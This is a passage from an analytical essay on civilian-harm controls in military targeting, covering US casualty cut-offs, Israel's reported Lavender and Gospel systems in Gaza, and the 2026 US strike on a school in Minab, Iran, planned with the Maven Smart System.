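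A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally not practical to produce statistics on how much a particular program reduced civilian casualties, because so many other factors affect them. That is a fair objection to measuring how many lives a program saves, but the military could still compare the number on the worksheet with the number of people harmed. Larry Lewis of CNA, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said this comparison was both practical and necessary, because predicted and actual outcomes differed. It could also help commanders. According to another Defense Daily article, if the estimates are systematically too high, correcting them would allow strikes that the military now avoids without good reason.

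Counts of actual casualties also have weaknesses. For 2025, the Pentagon included only incidents in which it thought civilian casualties "more likely than not" (Department of War, 2026). If it received ten reports of one death each and gave each a 40% chance of being true, the expected number of deaths would be four, but the official count would be zero. Estimates checked against that count would look too pessimistic.

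The military advantage is easier to check for one group of strikes in Iraq in 2003. Human Rights Watch (2003) examined 50 attacks on Iraqi leaders and found that none had killed its target, but together they had killed and injured dozens of civilians. The military could locate these men only to within a 100-metre radius, an area of about three hectares. By the rule of three, 50 failures in 50 attempts make a success rate above 6% unlikely. At 6%, strikes with an estimate of 29 civilian casualties each would cause about 480 civilian casualties for every leader killed. Garlasco, in calling 29 casualties "not a problem", compared them with the death of Saddam Hussein, when the fair comparison was with a small chance of killing him. Even the 2015 worksheet has no line for the chance that a strike will kill its target.

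### Who could stop a strike

The lawyer who protected Mullah Omar's companions could stop a strike because there was not yet a cut-off for civilian casualties. According to Gersten, Central Command wanted one so that commanders could tell lawyers to "stand down" if the estimate was below it. The law had not changed, so a lawyer could still advise that a strike below the cut-off was illegal, but he would be objecting to a strike within a limit that the president or the secretary of defense had approved. None of the accounts of these campaigns describes a lawyer or analyst stopping a strike below the threshold. Such refusals may have gone unreported, because a cancelled strike leaves no damage for journalists to investigate.

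Analysts had more influence over the calculation itself. An analyst who doubted the identification could halt the process. The Joint Chiefs also let analysts base the radius on either the nearest building or the weakest, and using the weakest could give a higher casualty estimate. An analyst uneasy about a strike could therefore push the estimate above the cut-off without openly opposing anyone, while one eager for the strike could keep it below. But the Joint Chiefs told commanders that the method should not be the "sole justification to impede or delay fires" on a legal target.

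Senior officers did not necessarily stop strikes above the cut-off either. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for a cut-off of 15, and said that Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". Gersten disliked cut-offs and was speaking loosely, so the figure is not a statistic. He may also have been reluctant to wake a general without a strong case, which would make Austin's record less surprising. But if approval was automatic, the cut-off made officers pause without giving them an independent second opinion.

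The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its method in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful. Garlasco thought broader work on civilian protection had replaced it, though the Pentagon has since cut the staff for that work. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought commanders still needed a number, or something like it, to force them to discuss how much harm was acceptable. Analysts still learn to fill in the casualty worksheet, which is on the course list the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) issued in August, but the joint method no longer has a fixed number to compare the result with. A commander can no longer use such a number to silence a lawyer, but an analyst who thinks 12 casualties are too many has also lost a rule that would send the decision to someone more senior.

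## Gaza: machine-generated target lists

The Pentagon dropped its fixed casualty cut-off in 2018, but the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) still used such limits when they went to war in Gaza in October 2023. The IDF also had software that proposed buildings and people to attack much faster than analysts could. Outsiders know about the limits and the software mainly from soldiers who spoke to journalists anonymously, and the IDF rejects much of what they said. According to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

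### How the tools reportedly pick buildings and people

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites to attack. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that the system's algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military targets, and give their coordinates. An intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a stock of targets ready for attack. *A mass assassination factory*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, reports that the Gospel also recommends the homes of suspected members of Hamas and its ally Islamic Jihad as targets.

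In November 2023 the IDF announced that its Gospel tool produced targets "at a fast pace" with minimal harm to civilians. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its new AI-based targeting unit produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

In +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers said that the Lavender software learned the characteristics of known militants and then searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target, and at its peak the list held 37,000 names. An Israeli intelligence commander, writing under a pen name in 2021, said that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every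 few months, for example, might raise a score on a similar machine. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man marked as a potential target came home.

A score of 80 would mean an 80% probability only if someone had checked that about 80 of every 100 people with that score were militants. None of the officers describes such a check.

The IDF told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the IDF had no AI system that tried to predict whether a person was a terrorist. This account appears to conflict with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, he described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold."

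The word "database" may still be accurate. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, also describes Lavender as a database, which listed suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. But that description doesn't explain how the names got into it.

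### The check between list and strike

A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant. He checked only that the target was a man, because the militant groups have no women in their armed wings. Someone still had to examine the expected harm to civilians, but B. said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The IDF replied that its directives require an analyst to verify every target independently.

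Kingsley found that practice varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. In other units, according to three officers, a listing by Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Both accounts could be true, since a directive can require a check that some units skip.

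In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues call early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. They cite only the Washington Post investigation. The Jerusalem Post's summary of that investigation describes the vetting of tunnels, rockets and other military sites, whereas B. was talking about junior militants, so both accounts could be accurate.

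The two accounts are also closer than the footnote suggests. B. said that the protocol required only one check, which took 20 seconds, and he did not complain of having too little time. If commanders had decided that a Lavender score plus a male voice was enough, an officer who approved dozens of names a day was following the norm and need not have been biased towards the machine. Kahn and colleagues may therefore be right that commanders set the standard, but a standard set by commanders is not necessarily strict.

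The accounts differ more on how much justification an officer needed to accept a name. The IDF says analysts needed independent evidence. According to +972 Magazine, the army asked officers to treat Lavender's output almost as an order and did not require them to look at the raw intelligence, so an officer who wanted to refuse had little to base an objection on. A refusal also did little to slow the campaign. One officer said that if something averted an attack, "you immediately move on to the next target", with another 36,000 waiting.

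### The error accepted in naming a person

According to +972 Magazine, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool for about the first two weeks of the war. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army approved Lavender for general use on that basis, which meant accepting that about one name in ten was wrong.

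The sample was large enough for a rough estimate. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 mistakes, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 13%. But that estimate applies only to the threshold used when the sample was taken. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers "attacked at a lower threshold". If a list has 20,000 names, 10% of them wrong, and a lower threshold adds 5,000 names, 40% of them wrong, the error rate for the whole list rises to 16%, although officers may still be quoting the original 10%.

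The definition of a militant also changed. B. said it was sometimes broad enough to include police and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the developers had included such workers in the training data as Hamas operatives. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some of these people as correctly identified.

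The 10% error rate also does not cover every way of hitting the wrong person. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides verification into deciding who is legally a target, classifying a person as one, and identifying and locating him. The sample tested only the classification. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, which is a failure to identify the person holding it. If, for example, 90% of names are right and officers find the right man in 90% of those cases, only 81% of strikes are aimed at a militant.

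The army plausibly tolerated more error than before, because officers had previously cross-checked evidence at length for each senior commander they wanted to kill in his home. But none of these accounts gives an error rate for that earlier process, so there is no way to measure the change.

### The civilian deaths accepted in a strike

Even if every name on Lavender's list had been correct, a commander would still have had to decide how many relatives and neighbours could die with each militant. Kingsley traces how the military's leaders changed the limit on how many civilians an officer could put at risk, and the newspaper verified the orders with officers who knew their content.

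| Date | Reported rule |
|---|---|
| Before the war | Often no civilians at risk, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike |
| 8 October | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | No daily limit |
| 5 November | Special permission to endanger more than 10 in strikes on low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |
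| Late January 2024 | Special permission for nearly all strikes that endanger more than 10, except those on the most senior commanders |

The order of 7 October also let officers target the lowest-ranking fighters, which the military had seldom done in earlier wars. Senior generals, or sometimes politicians, approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that each endangered more than 100 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said they remained lawful, citing the scale of Hamas's attack, its tunnels and its fighters' practice of hiding among civilians.

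The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine remembered similar limits, of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and then rose again, a change that Kingsley does not report. The IDF denied setting acceptable harm by category and said commanders weighed each strike individually.

Staying below the limit depended on an estimate that was often crude. Kingsley reports that the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers then typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. In November 2023 a strike hit a house in a largely empty part of Gaza City that had 16 residents before the war. If 20% of people remained in the sector (an invented figure), this method would give an estimate of about three people in the house. But relatives had moved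 in, and by the count of two surviving brothers, 52 people were inside and at least 42 died.

Israeli Air Force analysts urged colleagues that month and the next to use more drone surveillance to check for civilians, but little changed for several weeks. The military also rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, according to 11 officers, so it had almost no way to tell how far off the estimates were.

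### Whether the software or the commanders loosened the norm

The evidence suggests that commanders loosened the limit on civilian deaths, and that the software then helped them keep up the bombing that the new limit allowed. They issued the order loosening it on 7 October, about seven hours after Hamas attacked and some two weeks before Lavender was reportedly approved for general use. A senior officer told Kingsley that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. Commanders halved the limit for many strikes in November, and no account attributes this to a change in the software.

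A comparison of Israel's wars in Gaza supports this reading. The first three columns use figures that +972 Magazine collected from the military and other sources.

| War | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

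The AI-based targeting unit was already operating in 2021, yet the military struck fewer targets per day than in 2008 or 2012. The pace tripled only in 2023, when the military also had looser rules. Much else was different in 2023, including Israel's aim of destroying Hamas, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules. But it suggests that the software alone was not enough to raise the pace.

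The software probably had more effect on how long the bombing could last. The air force used up much of its vetted target bank within days, 11 officers and officials told Kingsley. Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post (republished by the NZ Herald) that refilling the bank with AI let the campaign continue without interruption. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile the press reports with the military's account, finds no sign that the IDF denies using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

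The software may also have lowered the standard of proof for identifying someone as a junior militant. B. told +972 Magazine that officers checked Lavender's results more thoroughly at first, then cut back once it seemed to be right most of the time. Shuttle engineers relaxed in a similar way after each safe landing, although B.'s colleagues knew of the errors and had quantified them. B. also said that the statistical approach "sets you to a certain norm and standard". Another officer said the protocol was to go ahead without being sure of a particular case, because "you know that statistically it's fine".

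Commanders also pressed for more targets. B. said his superiors shouted at his unit to bring them more, and five officers told Kingsley that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number each day. Brigade commanders in Vietnam had faced similar pressure over body counts, but they had no program whose threshold they could lower to meet a quota.

Some decisions also moved down the ranks. One officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system "totally of my own accord". He later thought it a serious decision and said that nobody at a high level made such choices. The software let him expand the tracking in one step, without an order giving him the authority to do so.

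The witnesses disagree about dates, which affects how much of the bombing can be attributed to Lavender. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and ended mainly to save bombs. Another said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking system a few weeks into the war. If the first is right, most of these strikes came before the army approved Lavender for general use. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) warns that without privileged access it is difficult to establish what such software contributed to any particular use of force.

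### Scarce targets and restraint

The Israeli law scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that targeting software could increase destruction even if it made no mistakes and officers broke no laws. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises their argument, which begins with the law of armed conflict. That law forbids some attacks but does not require an army to attack every lawful target.

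Armies have left many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find or strike them all. Their limited capacity to find and strike targets restrained even armies that did not want to hold back.

Software can remove much of this scarcity. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. An army that strikes every target it finds would then come much closer to causing all the destruction the law allows. He thinks the danger is greatest where hostility between the two sides has already weakened their other reasons for restraint. He presents this as theory, not as a finding about Gaza.

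The point that the law permits attacks without requiring them is hard to dispute. The claim about scarcity is weaker, because an army can also run short of things that targeting software does not supply, such as bombs. Two officers told Kingsley that by November 2023 the air force was running low on the kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones. Its monthly use of munitions fell from nearly 15,000 in October and November to fewer than 2,500 between February and May.

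Targets may also have been less scarce than the illustration implies. Kochavi's figure of 50 a year is similar to Shereshevsky's 100, but at 50 a year the military would have needed 68 years to find the 3,400 targets it struck in 2008–09. It must have found targets in other ways too, such as through troops during the fighting.

Shereshevsky himself asks whether armies in such bitter urban wars would destroy much less without the software. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because many early targets in Gaza were buildings that the military could find without a scored list of suspected militants. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were "power targets", +972 Magazine's term for high-rises and public buildings. The magazine's sources said the military struck them mainly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, while the air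 force's chief of staff said that every one of these attacks had a legitimate military target.

Another objection is that the argument concerns lawful targets, while much of the criticism of the Gaza campaign is that officers did too little to establish whether targets were lawful. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) finds that speed and scale can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible, and that an army cannot excuse missing precautions by citing time pressure it created itself. If so, some of the extra destruction would be illegal, and the law already limits how fast an army may work through a list, though this limit works only if someone enforces it.

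The software might also improve some strikes. Shereshevsky accepts that it could help officers tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and his own experiment found no automation bias in decisions to approve strikes. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". But greater accuracy may not reduce the total number of mistakes, because the total also grows with the number of strikes, as it did for the imagined staff that went from ten strikes a week to 100. The table multiplies the numbers of targets in Shereshevsky's illustration by invented error rates.

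| Method | Targets a year | Error rate | Wrong targets a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Software, equally accurate | 18,250 | 10% | 1,825 |
| Software, half the error rate | 18,250 | 5% | about 913 |
| Software, same number of errors as the analysts | 18,250 | 0.055% | 10 |

The software would cause more mistakes in total than the analysts if it were wrong about more than one in 1,825 targets. If Lavender's list really had 37,000 names and 10% were wrong, it included 3,700 people who did not belong on it, though the military did not necessarily attack them all.

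The people who live under the bombing face the combined harm from all the strikes, although a commander could reply that equally accurate software still finds nine real targets for every mistake, and that the law assesses proportionality strike by strike.

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the law for strikes that use such software. One option is to presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, which would make something like the casualty cut-off legally binding but still allow any number of strikes below it. Another is to permit these strikes only against high-value targets. That would reduce the number of strikes, but states would have to agree on who counts as high-value. Shereshevsky also warns that stricter rules could encourage defenders to hide among civilians even more.

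The limit of 500 endangered civilians a day applied directly to the total, but it was very high and lasted only two days. Israeli officials told Kingsley it was a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, thought mid-ranking officers might instead have read it as a quota.

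## Iran, 2026: the Maven system and the Minab school strike

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American staffs planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, a program that combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen and recommends targets and weapons. Many of the first day's targets were fixed sites that analysts had entered in a database years before, unlike the unidentified militants whom Lavender reportedly searched for among Gaza's population. The database still listed one of these sites, a girls' school in the southern town of Minab, as a military facility.

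### What Maven does in a targeting staff

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to speed up its operations with AI. Google was an early partner but left after thousands of its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, described the system as "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Each dot on the system's map carries details such as coordinates, what is at the site and whether it is friendly or hostile. The American military has more than 25,000 accounts on the system.

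Most of the work of identifying a target happens long before a war. A former senior defence official described the process in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Specialists at two intelligence agencies study a building and designate it as a possible target, with several layers of oversight. The entry may not be reviewed again until a commander considers a strike. Planners then use Maven to generate a list of targets from the database, sometimes with the help of Anthropic's language model Claude. They can sort the list by, for example, distance or the probability of destroying each target.

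Reports differ on how much Claude does. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. Military Times reports that Claude also ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

A target list sorted by probability of destruction leaves out the probability that each building is still what the database says it is. If a missile has a 95% chance of destroying a building, and the building has a 90% chance of still being military, the chance of destroying a military target is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. A planner who sees only the first number has no reason to prefer a site checked last month to one that nobody has checked for ten years.

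Maven's record at recognising objects in images is also mixed. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Military Times, put its accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures may be out of date, and the error at Minab was in a stored record, so they have little bearing on the strike. An Air Force test in 2021 shows more clearly the risk of relying on confidence scores, because an experimental targeting program reported 90% confidence but was right only about 25% of the time.

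### One planner in place of a hundred

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a Bloomberg interview replayed by Democracy Now! that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He said that with Maven, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in Iran in two weeks. The last row of the table is calculated from his figures, assuming everyone worked 40 hours a week.

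| | Iraq, 2003 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planners | 50 to 100 | 1 |
| Planning time | Six months | Two weeks |
| Targets | About 1,000 | About 2,000 |
| Planner's time per target | 52 to 104 hours | 2.4 minutes |

Sankar was promoting his company's product and gave no source for the numbers. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike described a smaller gain, saying work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes.

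Both comparisons measure how quickly planners can turn existing intelligence into a target list. They do not count the people who produced that intelligence. Albergotti's sources describe thousands of people who gather information and study satellite photographs to build target lists before a war, and Maven did not replace them. The comparisons also do not measure how many targets were correct. A planner with 2.4 minutes for each target cannot compare old and new satellite images of it, so he has to assume that someone or something else has done so.

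### How a school stayed on the target list

As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its report on Minab. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. The many articles that repeat their reporting do not add independent confirmation. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

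The school site had once been military. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school building in the same compound as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to *Culisele atacului american*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's version of CNN's report. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school had its own website, and images from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the yard.

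Some American analysts noticed the changes, and in 2019 one of them recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official database from which staffs develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years late. Relying on press reports, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that staff had reviewed the site several more times after 2019 but nobody had updated the database.

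In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack. Analysts hurried to update thousands of target records, starting with missile sites, aircraft and whatever else seemed most dangerous to American forces. This was a reasonable way to protect pilots and sailors, but it left fixed sites until last, and the analysts ran out of time. Many of the records they did not reach were more than ten years old. Buildings don't move as missile launchers do, but their use can change, and the order of work did not account for that. The nuclear planners in Omaha similarly overlooked the risk of destroying too much.

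Staff entered the Minab site in Maven with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. People involved in targeting were highly confident that it was a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to The Free Press Journal's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

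An accurate collateral damage estimate might not have saved the school, because the target was misidentified and such estimates are based on the assumption that the identification is correct.

### The reviewers who were no longer there

A civilian-protection team might have questioned the target. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon hired specialists to map where civilians lived and worked and to suggest ways to attack that put them at less risk. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then cut these teams by roughly 90%. The team at Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that officials later refilled a few posts.

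None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because so few remained and partly because the command had decided not to involve them. They also said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

The best-documented change of norm in this case, skipping the civilian-harm review, did not come from software. The written rules had never required the review, but staffs had made it routine in recent years. Skipping it therefore broke no rule, and nobody had to justify doing so for each target. Target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, is also optional. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

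### The check that staff expected Maven to make

Officials involved in the inquiry said some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence about potential targets. The officials did not know why those people expected this.

If their account is right, people had stopped doing a check because they believed the tool did it. To illustrate how much difference such a belief can make, suppose that ten of 1,000 listed targets have become civilian buildings. Three people review the list in turn, and anyone who looks at recent images catches 70% of the remaining errors.

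| What the three reviewers do | Civilian buildings left on the list, on average |
|---|---|
| All three look at recent images | 0.3 |
| One looks, and two rely on that check | 3 |
| All three rely on software that does not check | 10 |

Every row of the file shows three approvals, so a commander reading it could not tell whether three people had checked the list or nobody had. The officer on the Vincennes who passed on a false altitude had made a similar assumption about his colleagues, but he could at least have asked them what they had seen.

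An individual who waits for a warning that the software was never designed to give makes an error of omission. Waiting this way becomes a norm when the whole staff does it and no one has to explain why they did not check for themselves. Bloomberg's sources speak only of "some" personnel, so the evidence for individual error is stronger than the evidence for a new norm. Investigators examined computer logs, according to the Free Press Journal's summary. If those logs show how often staff opened the underlying images before and after adopting Maven, they could settle whether the norm changed, but no such comparison is public.

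The military already tolerated old information before it had Maven. The Decoder reports that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. In Minab, people failed to correct the record for years, mostly before the Pentagon made Maven central to its work. Maven did not create this error, but it may have weakened the last check before the strike, which should have caught it.

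### Warnings that commanders set aside

According to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that intelligence on some Iranian targets was years old and needed checking (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). This complicates the account in which staff waited for a warning that never came. A target with such an alert needed a senior officer's approval before it could go on the strike list. Two of the sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

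Both accounts could be true. None of the reports identifies the platform that issued the alerts as Maven, so junior staff may have trusted Maven to catch problems while another system sent warnings to their superiors. But the two accounts suggest different remedies. Staff who expect too much of a tool need to learn what it does not check, while commanders who approve a target despite a warning need more time or a superior who will overrule them.

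The rule that sent these targets to a senior officer was sound in principle, but it failed because the officers who could accept the risk were also under pressure to produce targets. The number of alerts may have made matters worse. If hundreds of targets carry the same warning about old data, a commander cannot tell from the warning which of them has become a school.

Checking all 3,000 sites may have been feasible. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare old and new images of a site and search for it online, the work would have taken 500 hours, or five ten-hour days for ten analysts. The ten minutes are a guess, and suspicious-looking sites would have needed longer. Still, the senators noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is harder to excuse than rushing under attack,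 especially in a war that a government starts by choice.

United Nations investigators were harsher. They found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". They saw reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

### Whether anyone objected

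None of these accounts describes anyone arguing in February 2026 against striking the Minab site. The closest thing to an objection is the analyst's 2019 note, which may have been only a remark that the site had changed. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) calls the note a concern and asks why officials ignored it. If the note never left the separate tool, though, the commanders of 2026 never saw it and so could not have ignored it.

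The analyst needed only to get one database entry changed, not to contradict a general, so the difficulty was procedural as much as a matter of courage. But writing a note in one system changed nothing in the other, and later reviewers kept the old classification. It is not public whether the analyst tried to take the matter further, or whether anyone rewarded or criticised the attempt. Kaine also asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what review must follow. These questions matter more than who ignored the note, because a doubt recorded in the wrong place has no effect.

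A planner in February would have found it hard to object without looking for newer images, because everything in the file indicated that the site was military. The alerts about old data gave the commanders reason to doubt the list, but overriding it meant delay and fewer targets for the first day, while accepting it required only an approval.

### Competing accounts of who was to blame

The former officials and others who spoke to Albergotti blame human error. They say analysts failed to notice changes in satellite images, missed public information about the school, or did not add it to the database. Albergotti adds that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information and even an internet search might have revealed the school.

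Later reporting confirmed the first part of this argument, that the record was wrong because people had not corrected it. But the article appeared on 18 March, before the investigators submitted their findings in April, so its sources could not take account of what staff later said about Maven. The article shows where the error came from, but not why nobody caught it. Albergotti also quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, as warning that staffs might rely too much on machine outputs and cut short "critical human review". According to The Decoder, Shanahan later said there was no excuse for a command that did not verify its intelligence.

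Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often form their own understanding of what such a tool does, which can differ from the contract. Palantir may therefore be right about its obligations, but some of Central Command's staff may still have expected more from Maven than the company had promised.

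After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They will help if staff treat them as an extra check. But they could also reinforce the belief that checking is the software's job, and staff would then be less likely to look for errors that the functions miss.

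A third position is that the commander is responsible, whatever the software did. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former intelligence director at Central Command, said that a commander would ultimately answer for a strike, "not a machine or a software engineer". Central Command referred CNN's questions to the inquiry. Gibson's principle gives commanders a strong reason to ask how a target was checked, but is not evidence that they did. A person can make the final decision on a strike without examining any of the evidence for it.

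### What the military has learned from the strike

The staff that approved this strike had an outcome to learn from, which an officer who refuses a strike does not. Central Command completed an initial review on 6 March, and its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered a full investigation the next day. Hegseth said a general from outside the command would lead the investigation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran*.

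Lessons from the strike seem to have spread slowly. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that the military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week but had not ordered the third by early July. In that stage, analysts study all the relevant intelligence on a strike, and Cohen's sources said the military almost always does this after a notable one. They also said that Central Command had restricted the investigators' findings to a handful of officers, although commanders who were still striking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

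A U.S. official gave Cohen a different explanation. He said the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run together because the investigation had to be independent of any agency with a role in the strike. This is a fair reason to keep the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had supplied the outdated information, from judging its own work, but a weaker one for withholding practical warnings from other planners. Cohen's sources suspected another motive. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

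In October, sources told Bloomberg that Pentagon leaders intended to withhold the Minab report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress were considering defence bills that would force the Pentagon to hand over the report.

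### Early use of Maven in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less likely overall. Shabibi (2026) examines this question in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars published that November, using the case of Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's algorithms at Baledogle air base in December 2017. At that stage, Maven was mainly computer vision software that picked out people and vehicles in drone footage. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after its introduction and that he found no evidence that it had made strikes safer.

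The second finding is the stronger one. Maven's supporters had hoped that its greater accuracy would protect civilians, and the evidence from Somalia does not support that hope. It is much harder to show that Maven caused the increase. The military has not disclosed which strikes used the algorithms, so outsiders can only compare periods before and after Maven arrived, and other things changed between them. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have raised the toll without any new software. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, also recalled Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan, which makes it a poor guide to how Maven performed elsewhere.

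Harm per strike would be a better measure than total harm, but it could hide part of Maven's effect. If the algorithms found more targets and commanders attacked them, as one would expect from the argument about scarce targets in Gaza, the extra strikes are a result of the software.

Shabibi's example from Syria shows how this can happen. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was judging the men inside to be a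 threat, a judgement no one would have had to make without the detection.

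## Planning staffs: tools that propose courses of action

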